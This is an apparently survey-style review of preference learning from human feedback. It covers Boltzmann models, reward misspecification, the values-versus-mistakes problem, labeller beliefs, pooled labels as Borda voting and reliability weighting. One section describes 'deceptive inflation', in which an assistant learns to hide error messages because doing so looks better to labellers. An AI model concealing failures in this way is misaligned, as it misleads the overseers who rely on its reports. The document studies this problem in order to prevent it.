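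People can also reveal how strong a preference is without making mistakes, if they have to decide under uncertainty. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the diagnosis is always certain, every sensible doctor makes the same decisions. If it is uncertain, the doctor treats when the probability of a heart attack is above some threshold. A threshold of 20% implies that the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The randomness is in the patient's condition, so the learner needs to know the probabilities the doctor faced instead of having a model of the doctor's mistakes.

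Learning from people's errors requires a model of how they err, and the wrong model can be worse than none. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated people with other biases as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its estimate of the reward could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one grid, a myopic person went to a small nearby prize because they didn't look far enough ahead to consider a large one, and the learner inferred that the small prize was worth nearly as much. Assuming the right type of bias usually helped, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

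Ghosal and colleagues' learner fitted β to the behaviour of myopic people and succeeded, which seems to contradict this. Chan and colleagues' learner kept β at 10, so overconfidence probably caused part of the harm.

### Three objections to the Boltzmann model

The formula treats every option as separate, even when several are nearly the same. If two equally good paths lead left and right around an obstacle, the model predicts that half of people will go left. If two near-copies of the right-hand path are added, the prediction falls to a quarter. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this online. With one path on each side, 47.5% of participants chose the left. In another group, which had one path on the left and three on the right, 41% chose the left, while the Boltzmann model, adjusted for the first group's preferences, predicted 23%.

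The error has the opposite effect when a learner infers a reward from demonstrations. The learner infers too little from a demonstration that resembles many other good trajectories, because it looks unremarkable, and too much from one that resembles few. Bobu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories surround it. On a real robot arm, this made inferences from single demonstrations more consistent for two of three tasks, but made inferences from 12 people's combined demonstrations less consistent. Comparisons mostly avoid the problem because they have only two options.

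A second objection is that people's errors are often systematic. For any positive β, the model implies that labellers choose the better of two options more than half the time. So if a shared bias leads three quarters of labellers to choose the wrong answer, the learner will give that answer the higher reward, whichever single β it uses. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each label its own β. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, explains the label, and β falls as that estimate rises. With three biased labels for every sound one, the correct answer gets the higher reward once the biased labels' β is less than a third of the sound labels' β.

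Horter and colleagues trained models on simulated labels with this three-to-one ratio, and these models chose unbiased answers more often than models trained without the adjustment. But their test questions had known right answers. When the question is what people value, the learned reward will depend on what the judging model classifies as a bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labellers have no preference to express and answer only because the task requires it. A low β limits the harm from such labels, but there is no hidden reward to infer from them.

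The third objection is that the learner may be wrong about the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes they compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices. Likewise, someone who doesn't know about the corner route may send the delivery robot the usual way round. If the robot assumes they considered the corner and rejected it, it will infer a carpet penalty of at least 90 seconds per metre, even if the true figure is 60.

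Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the real and assumed choice sets. Most did little harm on average. The exception was when the assumed set included the best option, which the person lacked, and left out other options the person had. Mean regret was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 for the next worst kind, though a few disastrous cases accounted for most of that regret. In one case, a person with only bad routes picked the one that crossed slightly less lava. Every alternative in the assumed set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava.

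They suggest erring towards assuming a large choice set, which makes this worst case less likely. This doesn't help in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake was to include too many options in the choice set.

### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Every model of human choice is wrong to some degree, so a designer needs to know whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about this for rewards inferred from demonstrations.

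The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model, yet the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's action probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. Hong and colleagues point out that real people are unlikely to deviate from the model at exactly those actions.

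The encouraging theorem assumes that choice probabilities respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never turns them towards vanilla. The expected error then satisfies

E[‖learned weights − true weights‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, a measure of difference that is zero when they match. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood of a choice falls as the weights move away from the best fit. Halving D halves the bound. If choices hardly depend on some part of the reward, c is close to zero and the bound permits almost any error. Hong and colleagues set that case aside by assuming that the demonstrations identify the reward, which would exclude the building with no carpet.

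They also recorded ten people playing a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad whose position the learner doesn't know. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the players' real behaviour, the error in the inferred position shrank steadily. This is good evidence that better models of people help, though the reward had only one unknown number. The result is also consistent with Chan and colleagues' poor results, since a bound proportional to D allows large errors when the model is badly wrong.

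### Estimating reliability from the labels themselves

Developers of language models cannot easily run a calibration round for every labeller, so recent methods estimate reliability during training. *REALM* (2026) treats each label as a mixture of the language model's prediction and a random guess, and estimates each labeller's share of guesses while training the model. It also uses β for reliability, but this β runs from 0 to 1 and has a different meaning from the rationality coefficient. The guesses have the same role as the random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for.

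Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how often each labeller reports a preference for either answer, or a tie, given the true preference. They alternate between inferring the true preferences from the labels and updating these rates. They then give more weight to pairs on which reliable labellers agree, because standard training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) cites work on AI judges in which ignoring differences in reliability led to biased estimates and overly narrow confidence intervals.

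Without known rewards, these methods have to judge labellers by how well their answers fit the model or agree with other labellers' answers. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that each comparison has one true preference. A labeller who disagrees with the others because they have different values will therefore get a low reliability score. If they disagree consistently enough, the method will count their vote as evidence for the answer they rejected.

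## Separating a person's values from their mistakes

If a method counts a labeller's vote as evidence for the answer they rejected, it assumes that the labeller reliably picks the worse option. A learner could assume the same about everyone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no record of people's choices could show this assumption to be wrong.

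A person can be modelled as a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The person's behaviour is then p(R). The planner covers the person's skills, biases and slips, and the Boltzmann model is one possible planner. A learner observes the behaviour and has to work out R without knowing p.

### One behaviour, three explanations

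Suppose someone can send the delivery robot the usual way round or straight across the carpet, and always sends it round.

| Person | How they choose | Reward for round | Reward for across | Choice | What a robot maximising this reward does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Highest reward | 0 | −2 | Round | Goes round |
| Anti-rational | Lowest reward | 0 | +2 | Round | Goes across |
| Indifferent | Always round | 0 | 0 | Round | Either |

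Observing a person for longer doesn't separate their values from their mistakes, because an anti-rational person with reward −R always behaves exactly like a rational person with reward R. The ambiguity remains even if the learner can predict what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. If the learner cannot exclude any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half the worst possible regret.

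The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity, since reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every choice probability unchanged. Requiring β to be positive rules out the anti-rational reading, but that requirement is an assumption that does not come from the data.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. By this measure, some absurd pairs are among the simplest. One is the indifferent person in the table. Another is a person whose only goal is to do whatever they in fact do. The argument has two steps:

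1. Any pair that explains the behaviour can generate it, by running the planner on the reward function. A program for the behaviour therefore needs to be only slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair.
2. A program for the behaviour needs only a few more instructions to become a program for one of the absurd pairs.

If the simplest pair takes a million bits to describe and each step adds 50, the absurd pairs take at most 1,000,100. This assumes a programming language in which both steps are short, since a contrived language could make any chosen pair the shortest.

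The pair that people would consider reasonable might still be the simplest, so these steps do not show that simplicity selects an absurd one. A simplicity prior typically halves a program's probability for every extra bit, so being 100 bits shorter would be decisive. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the reasonable pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones. Their main argument is that it contains information that the behaviour lacks. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must specify how much of each price was due to this bias.

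However, extra information does not always require a longer program. If people's brains plan towards goals, the shortest program that produces their behaviour may do so too, and it would then already separate the goals from the planning.

The result about reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture. Jin and colleagues' robot minimised a cost, while other robots in this field maximise a reward. A program that minimises a cost does the same calculation as one that maximises the matching reward, and the two are about equally long, so a learner cannot use simplicity to work out whether high numbers are good or bad. The difference matters only once the learner extracts the numbers and maximises them, which is disastrous if they were costs.

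Physics also divides its explanations into laws and starting conditions, but this argument is weaker there because physicists can test a law by changing the starting conditions. A learner cannot give someone different values and observe what they do, although it can sometimes ask them to pursue a known goal.

### Assumptions that could settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need normative assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, and that observation cannot confirm these assumptions. The usual assumption is that people are roughly rational. This rules out the anti-rational person but leaves subtler ambiguities. Suppose someone sends the robot the usual way round instead of across two metres of carpet at the corner. They may know that the corner saves 3 minutes, and be willing to give up at least 90 seconds per metre to keep the robot off the carpet.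 Or they may be willing to give up only 60 seconds per metre, but believe that the corner saves 1.5 minutes. Both explanations make the person roughly rational, but the robot should take the corner only if the second is true.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could infer people's biases from data. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner behind 7,000 simulated demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others. This method assumes the designer knows what people want in some tasks, and that people plan the same way in similar tasks. In another version, where no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. This version assumes that people are close to rational.

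The simulated demonstrators included myopic, overconfident and underconfident ones, each with and without random errors. The table shows the average share of the possible reward that a robot earned by acting on what the learner had inferred.

| What the learner assumed | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Faultless demonstrators | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrators | 80% |
| Some known rewards | 90% |
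| Nearly rational demonstrators, no known rewards | About 85% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-rationality | Under 3% |

Given the theorem, we would expect the collapse in the last row. The first four rows all use a neural network as the planner, and its approximation errors hurt its performance. When demonstrators made no random errors, an exact planning algorithm that ignored their biases did better than the network trained on known rewards for all six types of demonstrator. With random errors, the exact algorithm did worse for five of the six. Learning biases therefore helps when the simple assumption is badly wrong and the learned planner is accurate enough to justify replacing that assumption. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

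A learner could also assume that people's expressions of regret are accurate. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the phone. Under this assumption, they value the sword more. The same behaviour also fits an anti-rational reading, in which they want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail at lying. Letting the person act first makes that reading more complicated. If they repeatedly try to get the sword and then say they wanted it, the reading would need an explanation for why they succeed at pursuing the sword but fail at lying about it. But people also say they are happy with a present to avoid offending the relative who gave it, so the learner needs further assumptions about when to believe them.

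Psychology could narrow down the possible planners, because human brains work in particular ways. A reader of Armstrong's work suggests that simplicity might distinguish a physical person who skilfully pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome and reliably gets the opposite. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong (2019) replies that a preference is an interpretation we place on someone, not a fact about the world.

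A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows how knowing a person's decision process could help reveal what they want. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, because he seems confident, that his cards are better. Suppose we could read her decision process as a computer program. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above 50%, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is below 50%, she seems to want to lose.

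This works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables. Psychologists can show that an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay. Calling that change a bias is a further judgment, though almost everyone shares it. Designers can reasonably start from such shared judgments, but more data about behaviour cannot replace them.

### When people revise their own choices

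Someone who sends the robot across the carpet and then turns it back appears to be admitting a mistake. Economists have also treated revisions as evidence of mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which principles of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants could reconsider any choice that conflicted with a principle they had endorsed, and many changed their choices to fit the principle.

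These revisions are informative because people judged their choices by a standard they had accepted. Even so, turning the robot back has at least three explanations:

- The person wanted to protect the carpet all along, and sending the robot across it was a mistake.
- The person wanted to save time all along, and turned the robot back only because a colleague was watching.
- The person changed their mind, and neither choice was a mistake.

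Each explanation corresponds to a planner and a reward function that produce the same two actions. Treating the revision as a corrected mistake is therefore another normative assumption. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* makes this assumption explicit by classifying participants who revise their lottery choices to comply with a principle as having made choice mistakes. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) considers the alternative that people break such principles intentionally and consider it rational to do so. It notes that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could withdraw their support for a principle instead of changing their choice.

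Argument can change people's views about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about the rational choice after the researchers argued for one side. A designer has good reason to trust a person's later choice if the person has learned something relevant since the earlier one, such as how dirty the wheels are. If the person has only been pressured, the earlier choice may be a better guide to their values.

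### Labellers who cannot see what happened

People can also label against their own values because they have false beliefs about what the system did. Lang and colleagues (2024) assume that a labeller infers what probably happened from what is visible, then chooses based on the average reward under that belief. Standard training assumes the labeller saw everything, so it produces a system that maximises how good its work looks.

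In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. The numbers here are invented. A successful installation is worth 6 points, a reported failure −4, and a hidden failure −7 because it is harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and every success appears in the log. When the log is empty, the labeller thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried.

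| What the assistant does | True average reward | Average reward as it looks to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.65 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.7 |

Hiding errors looks best to the labeller, even though it is the worst option. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Honest reporting would look better only if the labeller believed that an empty log had more than a 57% chance of hiding a failure.

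Labellers who are too suspicious cause a different failure, overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to make a better impression. If labellers take a silent log to mean that the assistant skipped a step, it will learn to produce long, unwanted logs. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing past work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the same events always look the same to labellers, any suboptimal policy that standard training favours over the best one shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

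A designer who knows what labellers believe can correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which standard training failed. When they took the labeller's beliefs into account, training found the best policy in three of the four, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had been set to hide errors, so the labels could reveal only an average of the two rewards.

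Designers seldom know what labellers believe, and inferring those beliefs from labels brings back the problem of the unknown planner. For example, a labeller who prefers empty logs may trust them too much, or may just like short logs.

Later work builds on this analysis. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) focuses on modelling what evaluators believe a system is doing. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem includes what people cannot predict as well as what they cannot see, and proposes simulating an answer's consequences before people judge it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates Lang and colleagues' result in terms of evaluation error, which is how good a policy looks minus how good it is. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error is favourable enough to offset how much worse it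 really is. In the table, hiding errors is 1.5 points worse than reporting them, but its evaluation error is 3.15 points.

### Labellers who misjudge what the system can do

A labeller who sees everything in a clip may still be wrong about what the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. A labeller who overestimates the car's driving ability will prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may drive off the edge.

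In Knox and colleagues' preference model, people judge decisions as if the system will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with whatever the labeller expects from the system. The best expectation for a labeller to have is then a realistic one. If the labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy satisfies

loss from the mistaken belief ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

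where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point costs at most 10 points. The proof covers small environments in which labellers compare single steps without error and the trained system follows every preference.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs, where a fixed share of its moves was random. When half the moves were random, labels from someone who knew this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for someone who thought none were random. When no moves were random, the correct belief led to an average return of 7.9, while the belief that half were random led to 3.5. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested.

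Researchers tested whether real people's beliefs affect their labels by asking 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. Some first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of videos. The car drove legally in both videos of each pair, but in one it drove faster and with less margin for error.

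After quality checks and balancing, the researchers analysed 138 people, 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers people gave with extremely high confidence, so it may not represent ordinary labelling. The crash video may also have made people more worried about accidents in general. But when asked what the car still needed to learn, those who had seen it crash expressed more concern about its safety, which suggests that their beliefs about this car had changed.

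A learner that ignores people's beliefs about a car's abilities could infer that they value slow driving when they only distrust the car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the system's limitations and showing them recordings of its current behaviour. The recordings must be representative, because leaving out failures would manipulate the labels.

### Labels with no settled preference behind them

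Even a perfect model of people's mistakes would not help if people had no stable preferences to infer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a reward function can represent human values at all, partly because people construct their preferences and partly because some values can't be compared on a common scale.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies decades of survey research to labelling. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate language-model answers from 0 to 100. They found 44 cases where someone had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart,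 and sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example of one person's ratings | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms it on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
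| Measurement artefact: the task or the rating went wrong | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use for training and represent differences in values |

These figures cover only inconsistent ratings, so they do not imply that 57% of all labels are non-attitudes. The sorting relied on judging whether the content gave people a reasonable basis for a preference, which is another normative assumption, though hardly controversial when the content is a reply to "Hello".

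Wording also affects people's ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, about 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The more consistent half of labellers also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and filtering out highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency does not simply average out. But the consistent labellers are not necessarily right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering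 would improve reward models trained on the remaining labels.

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues' approach is that existing models of noise can already handle unstable answers. If someone prefers one answer in 75% of contexts, a learner can treat that as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but argue that it fails when the person has no preference at all, or when the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as which option came first. To identify such cases, they recommend repeating a small share of questions, some with different wording or in a different order.

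Asking labellers the same question repeatedly cannot show whether they agree on what they are judging. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass every consistency test, and a learner could wrongly model their different readings of the word as different values.

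## What happens to disagreement when labels are pooled

For most reward models, developers pool the labels of many people and fit one reward function to them, as if one person had given them all. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that this treats differing labels as noisy estimates of a single true preference.

Suppose 100 labellers compare two answers. Sixty always prefer A and forty always prefer B. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry formula converts these shares into a gap in reward:

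r(A) − r(B) = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41

A hundred people who all preferred A by 0.41 points, but chose B by mistake 40% of the time, would produce the same labels on average as a group in which 60 people preferred A and 40 preferred B. The pooled model represents both groups with the same number.

The developer should treat the two groups differently. Always giving A suits the group in which everyone mildly prefers it, but in the split group it gives forty people the worse answer every time. For the split group, a system that asked users which answer they wanted would do better.

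### Asking the same person twice

Asking everyone the same question twice can distinguish independent noise from fixed disagreement, which is impossible with one anonymous label per person. If a 60/40 split comes from independent noise, each person gives the same answer both times with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If the disagreement is fixed, everyone repeats their answer. Eight people all repeating their answers would be strong evidence of fixed disagreement, since noise alone would produce that result only 0.5% of the time.

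Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version:

persistent disagreement = 2 × (D_between − D_within)

D_between is how often two different people disagree, and D_within is how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. Persistent disagreement is the variance between people's average answers, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. In the example, D_between is 48% under both explanations. If the labels are noise, D_within is also 48% and persistent disagreement is zero. If the group is split, D_within is zero and persistent disagreement is 0.96, the highest value possible with a 60/40 vote.

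The same vote could also come from people with no preference. If 20 labellers prefer A and the other 80 flip a coin because the form requires a choice, A gets about 60%. Repeating the questions doesn't always reveal this indifference. If every labeller is indifferent on 80% of occasions and picks A on the rest, self-agreement is 52%, exactly as with noise. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" option reveals how common indifference is, so a developer needs both that option and repeated questions to distinguish all three explanations.

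Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that standard estimation methods cannot use anonymous labels to estimate how much a reward gap varies between people. They can if each label is paired with another from the same person, and the two labels need not concern the same question. Public data often don't show which labels came from the same person. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that HelpSteer2, a well-known dataset, contains only aggregated scores without labellers' identities.

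Real labellers fall between 52% and 100%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of chatbot answers again, and chose the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Each person judged answers to their own questions, so there is no D_between to compare with these figures.

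*Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) reports disagreement both between labellers and within one labeller, for a task in which people sorted images by visibility. Two labellers chose different classes 53% of the time, and the annotator who supplied the reference labels changed 54% of them when relabelling images three months later. This suggests that little of the disagreement between labellers was persistent, though the second figure comes from one person and a different set of images.

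Lasting disagreement can come from something other than values, as the two readings of "helpful" showed. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people date it to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

### Pooled learning as an election

With more than two options, a pooled model must also combine people's different rankings into one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that it ranks options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each option by its average share of the vote against each other option.

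Suppose 60 of the delivery robot's users would give up 12 seconds to keep it off a metre of carpet, and another 40 would give up 60 seconds. Everyone chooses without error. The group of 60 ranks the straight route first, then the corner, then the usual way round. The group of 40 ranks the corner first, then the usual way round, then the straight route.

| Route | Vote against straight | Vote against corner | Vote against usual | Borda count |
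|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Across the corner | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Usual way round | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled model ranks the corner first, although a majority prefers the straight route to either alternative. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes puts the corner 0.31 points above the straight route, which implies that 58% of people would choose the corner over the straight route, but only 40% do.

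This happens because training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted average vote equals its actual average vote. Raising an option's score raises its predicted vote against every other option, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as the Borda counts. The corner's unanimous win over the usual way round makes up for its loss to the straight route.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda voting, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. In the carpet example, though, the result is easy to defend. The straight route is worth 2.8 points to each of the 60 and −2 to each of the 40, an average of 0.88. The corner is worth 2.6 to each of the 60 and 1 to each of the 40, an average of 1.96. Choosing the corner therefore loses each person in the majority 0.2 points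 and gains each person in the minority 3.

The result depends a lot on which options people compare, which is harder to defend. If the developer draws routes at random and the usual way round makes up less than a fifth of them, the corner gets less credit for beating it, and the pooled model ranks the straight route first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This dependence remains even with unlimited labels.

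Shirali and colleagues checked how common this is using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for groups of respondents, then calculated Borda counts under different mixes of options. Changing the mix could change the ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. Comparisons for language models are usually between a model's own answers, so retraining the model also changes the mix.

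Borda counting can also favour an option that nobody feels strongly about. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one third of users give a long summary 4 points, a medium summary 1 and a short summary 0. Another third give the short summary 4, the medium 1 and the long 0. The rest give the medium summary 1 point and the others 0. The long and short summaries both average 1.33 points and the medium averages 1, but the pooled model ranks the medium summary first.

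Labellers who understand the rule have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 people who want the straight route pretend to like the corner less than the usual way round, the corner's Borda count falls from 70% to 40%, and the straight route wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this makes RLHF vulnerable to strategic labelling.

Pooling can have these effects even when labellers share the same values, because their instructions may differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labels but is missing from the reward model's input, which can include the instructions. They used a dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored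 the harmful reply higher 4% of the time, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels. The model trained on both sets of labels scored it higher 25% of the time, although the developers had collected half of the data to prevent such replies.

### Strength of preference

Suppose 51% of people prefer A by 1 point, 49% prefer B by 10 points, and nobody makes a mistake. The pooled model gives a gap of ln(51/49), or 0.04, in favour of A, but B is better by 4.39 points on average.

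Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. For a minority, that information may determine whether they can afford college. Training on the pooled labels makes the chatbot mention the grants less often.

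A developer cannot work out the average reward from comparisons alone, even if the labellers make no errors. If the 51% had preferred A by 10 points and the 49% had preferred B by 1, every label would have been the same, but A would have had the higher average reward.

Labellers' errors carry some of the lost information about preference strength, as they did with a single labeller. If everyone in the original example is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the people who prefer A by 1 point choose it only 73% of the time, while the others almost always choose B. A's share of the labels falls to 37%, and pooling selects B. But once preferences are strong, even stronger ones barely change the choice probabilities. If 60% prefer A by 5 points and 40% prefer B by 50, A still gets about 60% of the labels, although B is better by 17 points on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons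 are not in general enough to rank options by average reward, even when labellers err this way.

Maximising the average also requires deciding how to compare one person's points with another's. Shirali and colleagues consider weighting everyone equally the natural choice, but add that this is a policy decision and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that gives full weight to the intensity of people's preferences could end up serving whoever holds the most extreme views.

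### How reliability models treat dissent

Some developers weight labellers by their estimated reliability instead of counting everyone equally. The classic method is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, which Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, describe in detail. It assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody has recorded. The usual procedure is:

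1. Take the majority's label for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each labeller's error rates by comparing their labels with that guess.
3. Guess the true labels again, giving accurate labellers more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In the simplest version, each labeller has a single accuracy, p. When there are two possible answers, a vote for A multiplies the odds that A is true by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote with

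weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A labeller who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

Suppose a labeller judges 100 items. On 80 factual items, they are 95% accurate. On the other 20, which concern values, they hold a minority view and match the majority only 5% of the time. On average, they match 76 + 1 = 77 of the estimated true labels. The model therefore gives them a weight of 1.21, whereas 95% accuracy on every item would give a weight of 2.94.

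The dissenter's lower weight applies to the factual items too. A careless labeller who matches the estimated truth 80% of the time on all items gets a weight of 1.39. When the two disagree about a fact, the model gives more weight to the careless labeller's answer, although the dissenter would be right 83% of the time. If more than half of the items concerned values, the dissenter's weight would be negative, and the model would treat their correct factual answers as evidence for the wrong ones.

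The full Dawid–Skene model gives each labeller a separate error rate for each true label, but not for each topic. Li and Yu mention later models in which labellers have different areas of expertise. Such a model could restore the dissenter's weight of 2.94 on facts. But on values it would estimate the dissenter's accuracy at 5% and assign a weight of −2.94, so each dissenting vote would count as strong support for the majority.

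Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, applies the same idea to comparisons. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), it gives each worker k a quality η between 0 and 1, because the ordinary Bradley–Terry model performs badly when workers differ in reliability. Its formula is

P(k prefers i to j) = η · σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − η) · σ(r_j − r_i)

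where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With probability η, the worker follows the shared rewards, and otherwise they follow the reverse. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes this type of model as a combination of Dawid–Skene and Bradley–Terry.

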